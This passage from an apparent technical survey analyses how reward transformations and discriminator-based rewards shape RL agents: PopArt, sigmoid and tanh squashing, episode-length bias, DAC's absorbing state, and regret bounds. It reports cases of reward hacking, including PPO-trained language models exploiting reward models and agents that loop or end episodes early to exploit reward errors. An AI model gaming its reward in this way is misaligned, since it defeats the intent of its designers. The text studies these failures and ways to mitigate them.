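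DQfD averaged 40,908 points in Private Eye over its best stretch of training, against 15,807 for the best previously published agent. This doesn't show how much the logarithm helped, because DQfD also had human demonstrations. Hester and colleagues gave the same transformed rewards to the comparison agents they trained, so their experiments do not compare the logarithm with clipping.

The signed logarithm suits rewards with a meaningful zero, such as game scores. A reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, so it is also arbitrary which outputs fall where the function is steepest. Raw outputs of 0 and 1 end up 0.69 apart, but if the reward model added 100 to every output, they would end up 0.01 apart.

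### Normalising the targets instead of the rewards

PopArt, the method that van Hasselt and colleagues proposed, leaves the rewards alone. It standardises the temporal-difference targets instead. The network outputs a normalised value n(s, a), and the program recovers the Q-value from it:

Q(s, a) = d · n(s, a) + m

Here m and d are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the targets. For each new target Y, the program updates them as follows, where β is a small step size and v tracks the average squared target:

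m ← (1 − β)m + βY  
v ← (1 − β)v + βY²  
d² = v − m²

The network then trains towards (Y − m) / d. Because each target updates the statistics before the network trains on it, the normalised target always lies within ±√((1 − β)/β). With β = 0.0001, this limit is just under 100, however large the original target is.

Changing m and d would by itself alter every Q-value. Suppose m is 0, d is 10 and the network outputs 1, so the Q-value is 10. If the statistics move to m = 5 and d = 20, the same output would mean a Q-value of 25. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer at the same moment. If that layer has weights w and bias b, and m′ and d′ are the new statistics, the program sets

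w ← (d / d′) · w  
b ← (d·b + m − m′) / d′

If b was 0 in the example, the weights halve and the bias becomes −0.25. The output is now 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the Q-value is 20 × 0.25 + 5 = 10, as before.

Van Hasselt and colleagues showed the value of this adjustment with a simple regression task. A network learned to convert binary numbers up to 1,023 into their values, but every thousandth example had a target of 65,535. Without normalisation, the large targets required a small learning rate, so the network learned the ordinary numbers slowly. With normalisation but no adjustment of the last layer, it learned faster, but its errors on the ordinary numbers jumped after each large target. The full method performed much better than either.

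In the Atari games, PopArt narrowed the range of gradient sizes from more than six orders of magnitude to less than two, while clipping narrowed it to almost four. The agent with PopArt and unclipped rewards did at least as well as the agent with clipped rewards in 32 of the 57 games. Measured as a percentage of the gap between random and human play, its scores were higher by a median of 0.4 percent and a mean of 34 percent. In Ms. Pac-Man, it hunted ghosts, unlike the agent with clipped rewards. Results in individual games changed a great deal in both directions, as one would expect when the objective changes.

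PopArt's great advantage over clipping and the logarithm is that it does not change the objective, so the best policy for the raw rewards remains the best policy. For the same reason, it does not protect against a bad reward model, and a mistaken reward of 100 still counts as 100. It also only partly solves the problem of drifting scale. If the reward model's outputs double, PopArt keeps the updates to a manageable size, but it is designed to preserve the old Q-values, so the agent still has to relearn them at the new scale.

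### What the sigmoid does

The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

sigmoid(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r))

With rewards in this range and γ = 0.99, every return is below 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so a DQN agent's true Q-values lie between 0 and 100 whatever the reward model outputs. SAC adds its bonus for randomness to these returns. The table lists the transformed reward for several raw outputs, the slope of the sigmoid at each one, and the return from earning that reward at every step of an endless episode.

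| Raw output | Reward after sigmoid | Slope | Endless return, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 1.8 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 11.9 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 88.1 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 98.2 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 99.97 |

A raw output of 0 becomes a reward of 0.5 per step, which gives a return of 50 over an endless episode. An agent that does nothing notable therefore gets half the maximum return. Like any constant added to the reward, this 0.5 per step matters only if the agent can influence when an episode ends.

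The sigmoid saturates, or flattens, at both ends, so large changes in the raw output there barely change the reward. This limits how much the agent can gain from an isolated error in the reward model. Suppose the raw output is 1 for a proper step and, by mistake, 50 for one particular state. Without a transformation, one visit to that state is worth 50 proper steps. After the sigmoid, the visit earns 1.00 and a proper step earns 0.73, so even a detour of one or two steps may not be worthwhile.

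The protection is much weaker if the agent can stay in the faulty state. Under the transformed reward, staying there forever is worth 100, against 73 for behaving properly, so the best policy is still to exploit the mistake. The sigmoid only reduces the advantage of doing so from 4,900 to 27. This is a serious limitation because Q-learning favours behaviour that the agent can repeat.

Saturation also nearly erases real differences between steps. If an adequate step has a raw output of 4 and an excellent one has 8, their rewards differ by only 0.018. Suppose the agent chooses between them once and both choices lead to the same future. The two Q-values are then about 98 and differ by 0.018. An estimation error of 1 percent in either value is more than fifty times that difference, so the agent may never learn which step is better.

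Where the sigmoid saturates depends on the zero point of the raw outputs, which comparisons between equally long clips do not determine. For example, two steps with raw outputs of 2 and 1 earn rewards of 0.88 and 0.73 after the sigmoid. Adding 10 to every raw output would fit the comparisons equally well, and it would not change the results in a task of fixed length if the agent received the raw outputs. After the sigmoid, however, the new outputs of 12 and 11 both exceed 0.9999, and the gap between them falls from 0.15 to 0.00001, which leaves the agent almost no usable reward signal.

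The scale of the raw outputs also matters. The sigmoid is almost a straight line near zero, 0.5 + r/4, so if all the outputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, it does little more than divide them by four and add 0.5. If they range from −50 to 50, it acts as a threshold, mapping nearly every output to a value close to 0 or 1. Standardising the outputs before applying the sigmoid sets both the zero point and the scale, but the program then has to keep the mean and standard deviation steady.

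The tanh function has the same shape as the sigmoid, since tanh(r) = 2 · sigmoid(2r) − 1. It ranges from −1 to 1, so with γ = 0.99 returns lie between −100 and 100. A raw output of 0 gives a reward of 0, whereas the sigmoid gives 0.5 at each such step. However, tanh saturates sooner, and a raw output of 2 already gives a reward of 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

### Why preserving the order of single rewards is not enough

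A sigmoid preserves the order of individual rewards, but it can change which episode the agent prefers because the agent maximises a sum of rewards. Suppose one three-step episode has raw rewards of 6, −2 and −2, which add up to 2, and another has 0.5 at every step, which adds up to 1.5. The first is better on raw rewards. After the sigmoid, the first earns 0.998 + 0.119 + 0.119 = 1.24 and the second earns 3 × 0.622 = 1.87, so the agent prefers the second.

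The same thing happens with every transformation in this section that bends the scale. Without discounting, the two returns are:

| Transformation | Rewards 6, −2, −2 | Rewards 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Better episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or PopArt | 2.00 | 1.50 | first |
| Division by 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | first |
| Clipping to ±1 | −1.00 | 1.50 | second |
| Signed logarithm | −0.25 | 1.22 | second |
| Tanh | −0.93 | 1.39 | second |
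| Sigmoid | 1.24 | 1.87 | second |

The sigmoid still reverses the order of the two returns when they are discounted. With γ = 0.99, the returns are 2.06 and 1.49 under the raw rewards, and 1.23 and 1.85 under the rescaled rewards.

The sigmoid can change the order of summed rewards because it is curved. Above zero, it rises ever more slowly, so it favours steady rewards over uneven ones. Two steps with a raw output of 2 earn 1.76 in total, while steps with 0 and 4 earn 1.48, although the raw outputs of both pairs add up to 4. Below zero, it rises ever faster, so it favours uneven rewards. Two steps with −2 earn 0.24, while steps with −4 and 0 earn 0.52. An agent will therefore avoid variation if its raw outputs are mostly positive and seek it if they are mostly negative. The same holds for chance, because the agent maximises expected return. For example, a coin toss between raw outputs of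 0 and 4 is worth less than a certain 2. Only a straight-line rescaling, such as dividing by a positive constant and subtracting another, is sure to preserve the order of all sums over the same number of steps.

Whether a reversal does harm depends on whether the raw reward was correct. If the reward model gave the 6 by mistake, the sigmoid has steered the agent away from that mistake. But if the 6 marked the moment when the robot picked up the object, the agent will learn to hover nearby instead of picking it up. The sigmoid's output is the same in both cases, so only a comparison with the true reward can tell them apart.

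### A sigmoid in the loss and a sigmoid on the reward

The sigmoid in the Bradley-Terry formula is part of training the reward model. It is applied to the difference between two clips' summed rewards and does not limit the rewards that the agent later receives.

Applying a sigmoid to each reward afterwards is a separate decision, and it can contradict what the reward model learned. For the two episodes above, the gap in raw returns is 0.5, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a person prefers the first with probability sigmoid(0.5) = 0.62. But an agent that receives the sigmoid of each reward prefers the second, even if the reward model fits the person's choices perfectly. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) applied a sigmoid in this way to reduce problems of scale in Atari games, though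 its agents used PPO.

Engineers can avoid the contradiction by making the bounded function part of the reward model. PEBBLE's reward networks end in a tanh, so the Bradley-Terry loss sums rewards that are already bounded, and training fits these bounded rewards to the comparisons. For the two episodes, the network could divide every reward by 8 and output 0.75, −0.25 and −0.25 for the first and 0.0625 at each step of the second. The returns are then 0.25 and 0.19, in the right order. However, the smaller gap lowers the predicted probability from 0.62 to 0.52, so the model may be unable to represent how strong a preference is when it depends on one decisive moment. This is less of a restriction over PEBBLE's 50-step clips, because the sums can differ by up to 100.

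Lee and colleagues say they added the tanh to make reward learning more stable, but their control experiments did not test it. PEBBLE's success therefore shows that a value-based learner can work well with a reward passed through a tanh, but it doesn't show that the tanh helped.

### Sigmoid rewards in language-model training

The most direct recent tests of these functions come from language models, and none uses a value-based agent. The reward model there usually scores a whole response once, at the end. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) used PPO with the reward log sigmoid(r − r₀), where r is the reward model's score and r₀ is the score of a reasonably good response to the same prompt. This function is almost a straight line for scores far below r₀ and almost flat for scores far above it, so training concentrates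 on poor responses. For helpfulness, they set r₀ to the estimated 85th percentile of the scores of the original model's responses. These models won more comparisons than models trained on the raw reward, at every distance from the original model, and relied less on tricks such as formatting answers as lists. Subtracting r₀ without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and using the log-sigmoid without r₀ made the results worse. Wang and colleagues explain that the comparisons used to train the reward model don't determine the zero point for each prompt, so a fixed zero may be too high for one prompt and too low for another.

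Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several transformations on a small language model, also with PPO. They measured how often another language model preferred the trained model's responses to those it gave before this training, correcting for length, so a score of 50 percent would mean no change. After one pass through the data, the model scored 0.1 percent with the raw reward, 0.03 with standardisation and 0 with clipping, all cases of severe reward hacking. It scored 48 percent with the log-sigmoid, 67 with rescaling to the range between the lowest and highest reward so far, and 71 with sigmoid(r − r₀). Clipping may have failed because its limits were the running mean plus or minus one standard deviation, so the ceiling could rise along with the rewards. In later experiments, the sigmoid did little for one of four base models,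 and it mainly delayed the collapse, improving the best version reached during training only slightly. *PCTD* (2026) still uses the method, rewarding a language agent with the sigmoid of the difference between its score and that of an expert's answer.

These results carry over to Q-learning only in part. Fu and colleagues think much of the benefit comes from the critic, the network PPO uses to estimate returns, because large rewards make its targets vary widely. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, and this supports their explanation. A Q-function also learns by regression on targets that contain the reward, so it might benefit in the same way. Fu and colleagues also prove that if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1 / (1 − γ)², but this bound applies equally to tanh and to clipping to ±1. The larger difference is that a language model's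 response gets a single score, whereas a robot or a game-playing agent gets a reward at every step. An increasing function cannot reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt, but when it is applied to the reward at every step, it can change which of two trajectories has the higher return.

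## Rewards made from a classifier's probability, and their effect on episode length

A success classifier or discriminator outputs a probability between 0 and 1, but engineers usually take a logarithm of it before giving it to the agent as a reward. The common ways of doing this rank single steps in the same order but differ in the sign of the reward, which can determine whether an agent finishes its task, avoids finishing it or ends the episode as soon as it can.

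### Three rewards from one discriminator

The last layer of a discriminator is a sigmoid, so D = sigmoid(f), where f is the network's raw output. Since 1 − D = sigmoid(−f), two rewards follow directly, and adding them gives a third:

−log(1 − D) = log(1 + e^f), which is always positive  
log D = −log(1 + e^(−f)), which is always negative  
log D − log(1 − D) = f, which can take either sign

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the 2016 method that made discriminator rewards popular, uses −log(1 − D) as its reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a later variant, uses f. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara call f a neutral reward in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020). Some robot systems use the logarithm of a success classifier's probability, which is always negative.

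| f | D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | −4.018 | −4 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.127 | −2.127 | −2 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 2.127 | −0.127 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 4.018 | −0.018 | 4 |

The positive reward is nearly the same for a poor step as for a terrible one, and the negative reward is nearly the same for a good step as for an excellent one. Papers define D differently, so it is worth checking the definition before copying these formulas. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that some papers, including the original GAIL paper, define D as the probability that a step did not come from the expert, which makes the always-positive reward −log D.

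### Why the sign matters when an episode can end

An agent receives no reward after an episode ends, so ending early forgoes any positive rewards still to come and avoids any negative ones. If the classifier's probability D is 0.5 at every step and γ = 0.99, a reward of −log(1 − D) gives a return of 6.6 for a 10-step episode and 43.9 for a 100-step one, so maximizing return favors the longer episode. With a reward of log D, the returns are −6.6 and −43.9, so it favors the shorter one.

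This effect comes from a constant shift. Near f = 0, the positive reward is approximately 0.693 + f/2 and the negative one is approximately −0.693 + f/2, so they differ by a nearly constant 1.39 per step. Adding a constant c to the reward at each step is harmless in an endless task, but in an episode of T steps it adds c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ) to the return, which depends on T.

A negative reward can teach a walking robot to fall if falling ends the episode. If D = 0.5 on ordinary steps and D = 0.01 on a fall, then with the reward log D and a discount factor of 0.99, another 100 steps of walking total −43.9, while falling gives −4.6 once. The best policy is to fall immediately. Under the neutral reward, walking gives 0 and falling still gives −4.6, so the robot keeps walking.

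However, the neutral reward is neutral only once the agent resembles the expert. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells the agent's clumsy steps from the expert's. If it gives all of them D = 0.1, the neutral reward is −2.2 per step, 100 more steps lower the return by 139, and the agent again does better by falling. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) describe this in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* as a common failure of AIRL, whose agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

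*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks designed to detect such biases. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step has a true reward of +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the +1 task and did worse than random in the −1 task. A third GAIL implementation had the opposite bias. These implementations used on-policy learners, but the bias comes from the rewards and would also affect a Q-function.

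### An agent that prefers to loop

Kostrikov and colleagues also show that a perfectly trained discriminator can make a detour look better than the expert's own path. In their example, the expert goes from a start state to a middle state and then to a goal, which ends the episode. The agent goes from the start to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal.

The best possible discriminator compares how often each of them takes a given step. Moving from start to middle makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so D = 0.5. Moving from middle to goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so D = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. The expert never goes back, so D = 0 for that step. Under −log(1 − D), the three rewards are 0.693, 1.099 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

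direct path: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78  
looping path: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44

The agent therefore prefers to loop. Going back earns nothing, but it lets the agent collect the reward for the first step twice. The direct path would be better only if γ were below about 0.73, far lower than the values most systems use. (The paper prints rewards of 0.3 and 0.477 because it uses base-10 logarithms. This divides every return by the same number, so the conclusion is unchanged.)

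Jena and colleagues extend the argument to an agent that never finishes. Their idealised discriminator gives a reward of R for every expert action and 0 for any other. One step before the goal, the agent can finish and earn R, or alternate between wrong and right actions forever and earn a discounted total of γR / (1 − γ²). Looping is better whenever γ exceeds 0.618, and at γ = 0.99 it is worth almost 50 times as much as finishing. If wrong actions earn −R instead of 0, looping is worth −R / (1 + γ), which is always less than the R earned by finishing. They use this result to argue for neutral rewards, but the argument assumes that the discriminator already recognises when a learning agent takes an expert action and rewards it in full.

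### DAC's learned reward for the end of an episode

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), proposed by Kostrikov and colleagues, removes the assumption that ending an episode is worth zero. Textbooks often describe the end of an episode as a move into an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where it always earns zero. DAC adds this state to both the expert's and the agent's recordings, and the discriminator learns a reward for it as for any other state. The program marks the absorbing state by adding a number to every observation, which is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. It sets all the other numbers in the absorbing state to 0.

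If the absorbing state earns r at every step, the return from the last real step is that step's own reward plus γr / (1 − γ). In the three-state example, suppose the discriminator gives the absorbing state D = 0.5, so that r = 0.693, and the other rewards stay the same. The direct path then has a return of 69.7 and the looping path 69.0. The agent now prefers the direct path because looping delays the absorbing state's rewards.

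The theory of reward shaping explains why this works. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. Over an episode these terms cancel except at the beginning and the end, so they do not change which policy is best. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) shows that a shaped version of the true reward is good enough for imitation, and its conditions include that the potential is zero after the last step. A constant reward c per step corresponds to a potential of −c / (1 − γ) everywhere, which breaks that condition. To satisfy it, the reward for the last step would have to be c / (1 − γ) instead of c. An absorbing state provides this total by continuing to give c, discounted, at every later step.

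DAC trains its policy with TD3. Each time it draws transitions from the replay buffer, it recomputes their rewards with the latest discriminator so that they aren't stale. The discriminator also takes its examples of agent behaviour from the buffer, so it compares the expert with a mixture of all past policies instead of the current one. In theory, each example needs a weight to correct for this, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that DAC worked well without the weights. They also penalised steep changes in the discriminator's output to reduce overfitting.

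On simulated robot tasks with four expert demonstrations, DAC needed about a tenth as many environment steps as GAIL on average. It did better than GAIL on every task within a million steps, while GAIL could need up to 25 million. The GAIL agents used the on-policy learners TRPO and PPO, so much of DAC's advantage probably comes from its replay buffer, and the comparison does not test the effect of the absorbing state.

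A more direct test used a simulated Kuka robot arm, which had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible in one task and push one block next to another in the other. People provided 600 demonstrations by controlling the arm in virtual reality. With −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely, while DAC quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues also trained TD3 agents with an AIRL discriminator, and report that these agents also needed the absorbing state to keep them from ending episodes early.

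### Agents that succeed with an uninformative reward

If the sign of a reward already favours the right behaviour, an agent can do well even when the discriminator has learned nothing. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. They fixed D at 0.5 for every step, so the agent earned 0.693 for each step regardless of what it did. It reached a true return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's. That was better than behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's actions directly, although this agent never saw a demonstration. An imitation agent's high score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that its reward model is any good. (An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can also do well with a constant reward if the dataset favours long episodes.)

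Jena and colleagues ran the same control on grid puzzles, where the agent should finish quickly. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey it must first fetch a key and open a door. In both, only reaching the goal ends the episode early. The other three puzzles can also end early in failure. GoToDoor ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the agent opens the blue door, even if it has not opened the red one first. DistShift ends when the agent reaches the goal or enters lava. All agents used PPO, including those with DAC's absorbing state, and each success rate comes from 60 episodes by three trained agents.

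| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant 0.693 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant −0.693 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| With absorbing state (DAC) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

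With −log(1 − D), the agents kept moving around until time ran out, despite having a thousand expert demonstrations. Agents trained with a constant negative reward and no demonstrations solved Empty in every episode and DistShift in about two thirds. They never solved RedBlueDoors, where the quickest way to end the episode is to open the blue door immediately. Judging by the difference in results between log D and the constant reward, the discriminator contributed nothing in Empty and a great deal in DoorKey and RedBlueDoors.

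The neutral reward did best or tied for best everywhere. The results for DAC suggest a weakness in using a single absorbing state. Every ending leads to that state and earns the same learned reward there, whether the agent opened the right door or the wrong one. Only the reward for the final step can differ between them, and it may be small compared with the value of the absorbing state. In GoToDoor, DAC's success rate was 0.26, about what an agent would achieve by opening doors at random. Jena and colleagues rebuilt DAC with PPO, so these results do not show how well the original TD3 version would have done.

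### Comparisons of reward shapes

These puzzles favour an agent that finishes quickly, whereas the standard simulated robot tasks mostly favour one that stays upright, which changes the ranking of the reward functions. Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight functions of D on six of these robot tasks. The table gives returns for five of the functions, using PPO agents with five demonstrations. Returns are scaled so that successful imitation scores about 1.

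| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| D | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| e^D | −0.01 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

In HalfCheetah and Reacher, episodes always run to the time limit, and every reward works. In the other four environments, a fall can end the episode, and only the two positive rewards with a minimum of zero work well. The reward e^D is also positive, but it gives at least 1 for any step, even one very unlike the expert's. Since e^D − 1 has much the same shape as D, the added constant probably explains most of the difference in performance between e^D and D.

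Wang and Li conclude that the bias towards survival may be less widespread than previously thought. Their experiments cannot establish this, because four of the tasks mostly require staying upright and there was no constant reward as a control. They also found that the neutral reward did poorly on BipedalWalker with PPO but very well with TD3, so results from PPO are an unreliable guide to value-based learners.

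The neutral reward also performed poorly in a comparison in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021). GAIL agents trained on it with PPO, without the absorbing state, had an average return of 13 on Hopper, while the demonstrations averaged 1,078. Such a low return would fit an agent that falls almost immediately, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

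The best evidence about value-based learners comes from Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than 500,000 agents on ten robot tasks. They varied over 50 design choices at random and used SAC, TD3 and the related D4PG, as well as PPO. In half of the tasks, episodes varied in length and longer ones went with better behaviour. On these tasks, −log(1 − D) did far better than the other rewards when there was no absorbing state, but its lead disappeared when they added one. Its advantage therefore came largely from its sign, not from better imitation.

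With the absorbing state in place, the neutral reward did best on all tasks with demonstrations by trained agents, and log D was only slightly worse. With human demonstrations, −log(1 − D) did best. Orsini and colleagues suggest that this is because the agents could not reproduce the human recordings exactly. People could stop when they considered the task done, while the agents' episodes always lasted 200 steps. In theory, the neutral reward, unlike −log(1 − D), penalises an agent without limit for doing something the expert never does. But they had human demonstrations for only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. The reward −f·e^f, which reaches −218 at f = 4, did much worse than the others, especially with value-based learners.

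More recently, researchers have searched for reward shapes automatically. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model write and combine 200 candidate functions, and trained a PPO agent with each on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders. The best was

0.5 · sigmoid(f) · (tanh(f) + 1)

The new function lies between 0 and 1 and is almost zero for poor steps. At f = −2, it gives 0.002, while GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), gives 0.127. Chirra and colleagues observed that nearly random behaviour tends to have f values around −2, so GAIL rewards an agent for surviving while it acts almost at random. The new function raised the return in Space Invaders by 12.5 percent over GAIL's and did better overall on two similar games. It also did better on average on robot tasks with a fixed length of 1,000 steps, where the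 neutral reward was competitive. The neutral reward did poorly in the games, whose length varies, and Chirra and colleagues think its mostly negative values encouraged agents to end the game early. However, the new function is always positive, so it could encourage looping in a task that the agent should finish quickly.

### Episode endings when the Q-function supplies the reward

Some imitation methods learn a Q-function directly, without a separate discriminator, and compute the reward from it as r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′), where V(s′) is the value of the next state. Training pushes this implied reward towards a high number on the expert's steps and a low number on the agent's. The reward's sign still affects episode length in IQ-Learn, one of these methods, because it assumes that the value after an episode ends is zero. If the low number is −2 and γ = 0.99, an agent that carries on can receive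 a discounted total as low as −200, while one that ends the episode immediately receives −2.

*LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) replaces that zero with r / (1 − γ), where r is the high number if the expert reached the end and the low number if the agent did. An ending by the agent is then worth −200, the same as continuing to earn −2 forever, so the agent can no longer avoid the negative rewards by ending the episode. The paper tested this change in a task where a moving point has to reach a central area and avoid another area that ends the episode. The agent reached the centre reliably with the new value but not with the zero. LS-IQ also matched or beat the other methods on simulated walking tasks, but it included several other changes, one of which significantly improved performance by itself.

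LS-IQ limits the size of the implied reward by penalizing its square. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves that a similar penalty, together with a penalty on how far the policy departs from a reference policy, lets an imitation method learn quickly. The bound on the method's error is proportional to 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice episodes and N is the number of demonstrations. The proof covers tasks with a fixed number of steps, where adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy.

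The choice of terminal value also affected results in *RAPID* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025), which used SAC to train drones to fly between trees at high speed. An episode ended when the drone reached its goal or hit something. The baseline was a version of LS-IQ that learned the value of the end state through ordinary temporal-difference updates, with rewards of +2 and −2. The new method calculated that value from the formula and lowered the +2 to 0, because the agent had been receiving high rewards for endings dangerously close to obstacles. The two methods otherwise had the same network and settings. In a simulated forest with one tree per 30 square metres and a goal 60 metres away, the average distance flown rose from 20 to 56 metres. Both changes were made at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

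In the drone experiments, the formula was more stable than learning the value gradually, whereas Kostrikov and colleagues had found it much less stable. One likely reason is that DAC's end-state reward comes from a discriminator that keeps changing. With γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies that reward by 99, so a change of 0.1 moves the target by almost 10. The drone's end-state rewards were fixed, so its targets did not move in this way.

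## Which reward errors matter, and how far apart two rewards are

Adding a constant to every reward can lead an agent to learn to end its episodes early, yet some much larger changes leave the best policy unchanged. A useful check on a learned reward has to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several ways to do this without training an agent.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

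A robot carries parcels from a depot to a shop. At each step it can stay or move to the other place. It earns 1 for each trip from the depot to the shop and 0 for anything else. If it starts at the depot and goes back and forth forever, its return with γ = 0.9 is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26. If it stays at the shop after the first delivery, its return is 1.

Doubling every reward doubles both returns, and multiplying by any positive number λ keeps all policies in the same order. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping, the theory behind DAC's absorbing state, is also harmless. Together with scaling, it turns a reward R into

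R′(s, a, s′) = λR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call two rewards equivalent if this formula turns one into the other.

With λ = 1 and a potential of 0 at the depot and −2 at the shop, the reward for a delivery becomes 1 + 0.9 × (−2) − 0 = −0.8, the reward for the empty trip back becomes 2, and the reward for staying at the shop becomes 0.2 per step. Going back and forth still has a return of 5.26, and one delivery followed by waiting still has a return of 1, even though the new reward is negative for deliveries and positive for driving back empty.

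The shaping terms cancel except at the beginning and the end, and in a task that never ends the last term shrinks to zero. Every policy's return from a starting state s₀ therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), which is zero for a start at the depot. For a value-based learner, the best policy's Q-function becomes

Q′(s, a) = λQ(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted potential is the same for every action in a state, so the action with the highest value does not change.

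Shaping is the only addition to the reward that is safe in all environments. Any other addition completely changes the best policies for some combination of reward and environment. In a single known environment, redistribution is also harmless. For example, if an action leads to one of two places with equal chance, rewards of 2 in one and 0 in the other are equivalent to a reward of 1 in both, because the agent maximises expected return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, state that two rewards put all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when scaling, shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other. Clipping and the sigmoid are not among these changes. For an agent like SAC, which gets a bonus for randomness, scaling can also change the best policy, but shaping and redistribution do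 not.

### A guarantee from small errors everywhere

A learned reward is rarely an exact equivalent of the true reward, so the next question is how much harm a small error can do. Suppose the learned reward differs from the true one by at most e on every transition. The learned and true returns of any policy then differ by at most

e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ)

Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the learned reward. J is the true return, as before, and Ĵ is the learned return. Then

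J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + e / (1 − γ)  
Ĵ(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π̂)  
Ĵ(π̂) ≤ J(π̂) + e / (1 − γ)

The first and third lines use the bound on the difference in returns. The second holds because no policy has a higher return than π̂ under the learned reward. Combining the three lines gives a regret, J(π*) − J(π̂), of at most 2e / (1 − γ).

With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, each policy's value is off by at most 1 and the regret is at most 2. If the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can reach 100, so a regret limit of 2 is a strong guarantee. With e = 0.5, the limit is 100, which every policy already meets.

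The regret can come close to the limit. Suppose the agent must choose once between earning 0.519 per step forever and earning 0.500 per step forever. If the reward model outputs 0.509 for the first and 0.510 for the second, both errors are within 0.01, but the agent picks the second, with a regret of 1.9.

The proof also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the learned reward. If it doesn't, the gap between its learned return and the best possible one adds to the limit on regret. The learned reward can be within e of a shaped version of the true reward rather than the true reward itself, because shaping changes every policy's return from the same start by the same amount.

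### Why a low average error is not enough

Researchers usually cannot check the error on every transition, so they measure the average error on collected data, which can be tiny even when the regret is large. Suppose a reward model is exactly right on 9,999 of 10,000 collected transitions and outputs 1 instead of 0 on the last. Its average error is 0.0001, a hundredth of the e in the example above. If the agent can repeat that last transition forever, doing so has a learned return of 100 with γ = 0.99. If the best alternative truly earns 0.5 per step, the agent gives up a true return of 50 for a true return of 0.

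The average error on the data limits the error in a policy's value if the data cover what the agent will do. Let ε be the average error, and suppose the policy makes no transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the data. The error in the policy's value is then at most Kε / (1 − γ). In the example, the agent repeats a transition that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data, so K is 10,000 and the limit is 100, which equals the actual error. If the agent reaches a transition that is missing from the data, no K is large enough and there is no guarantee.

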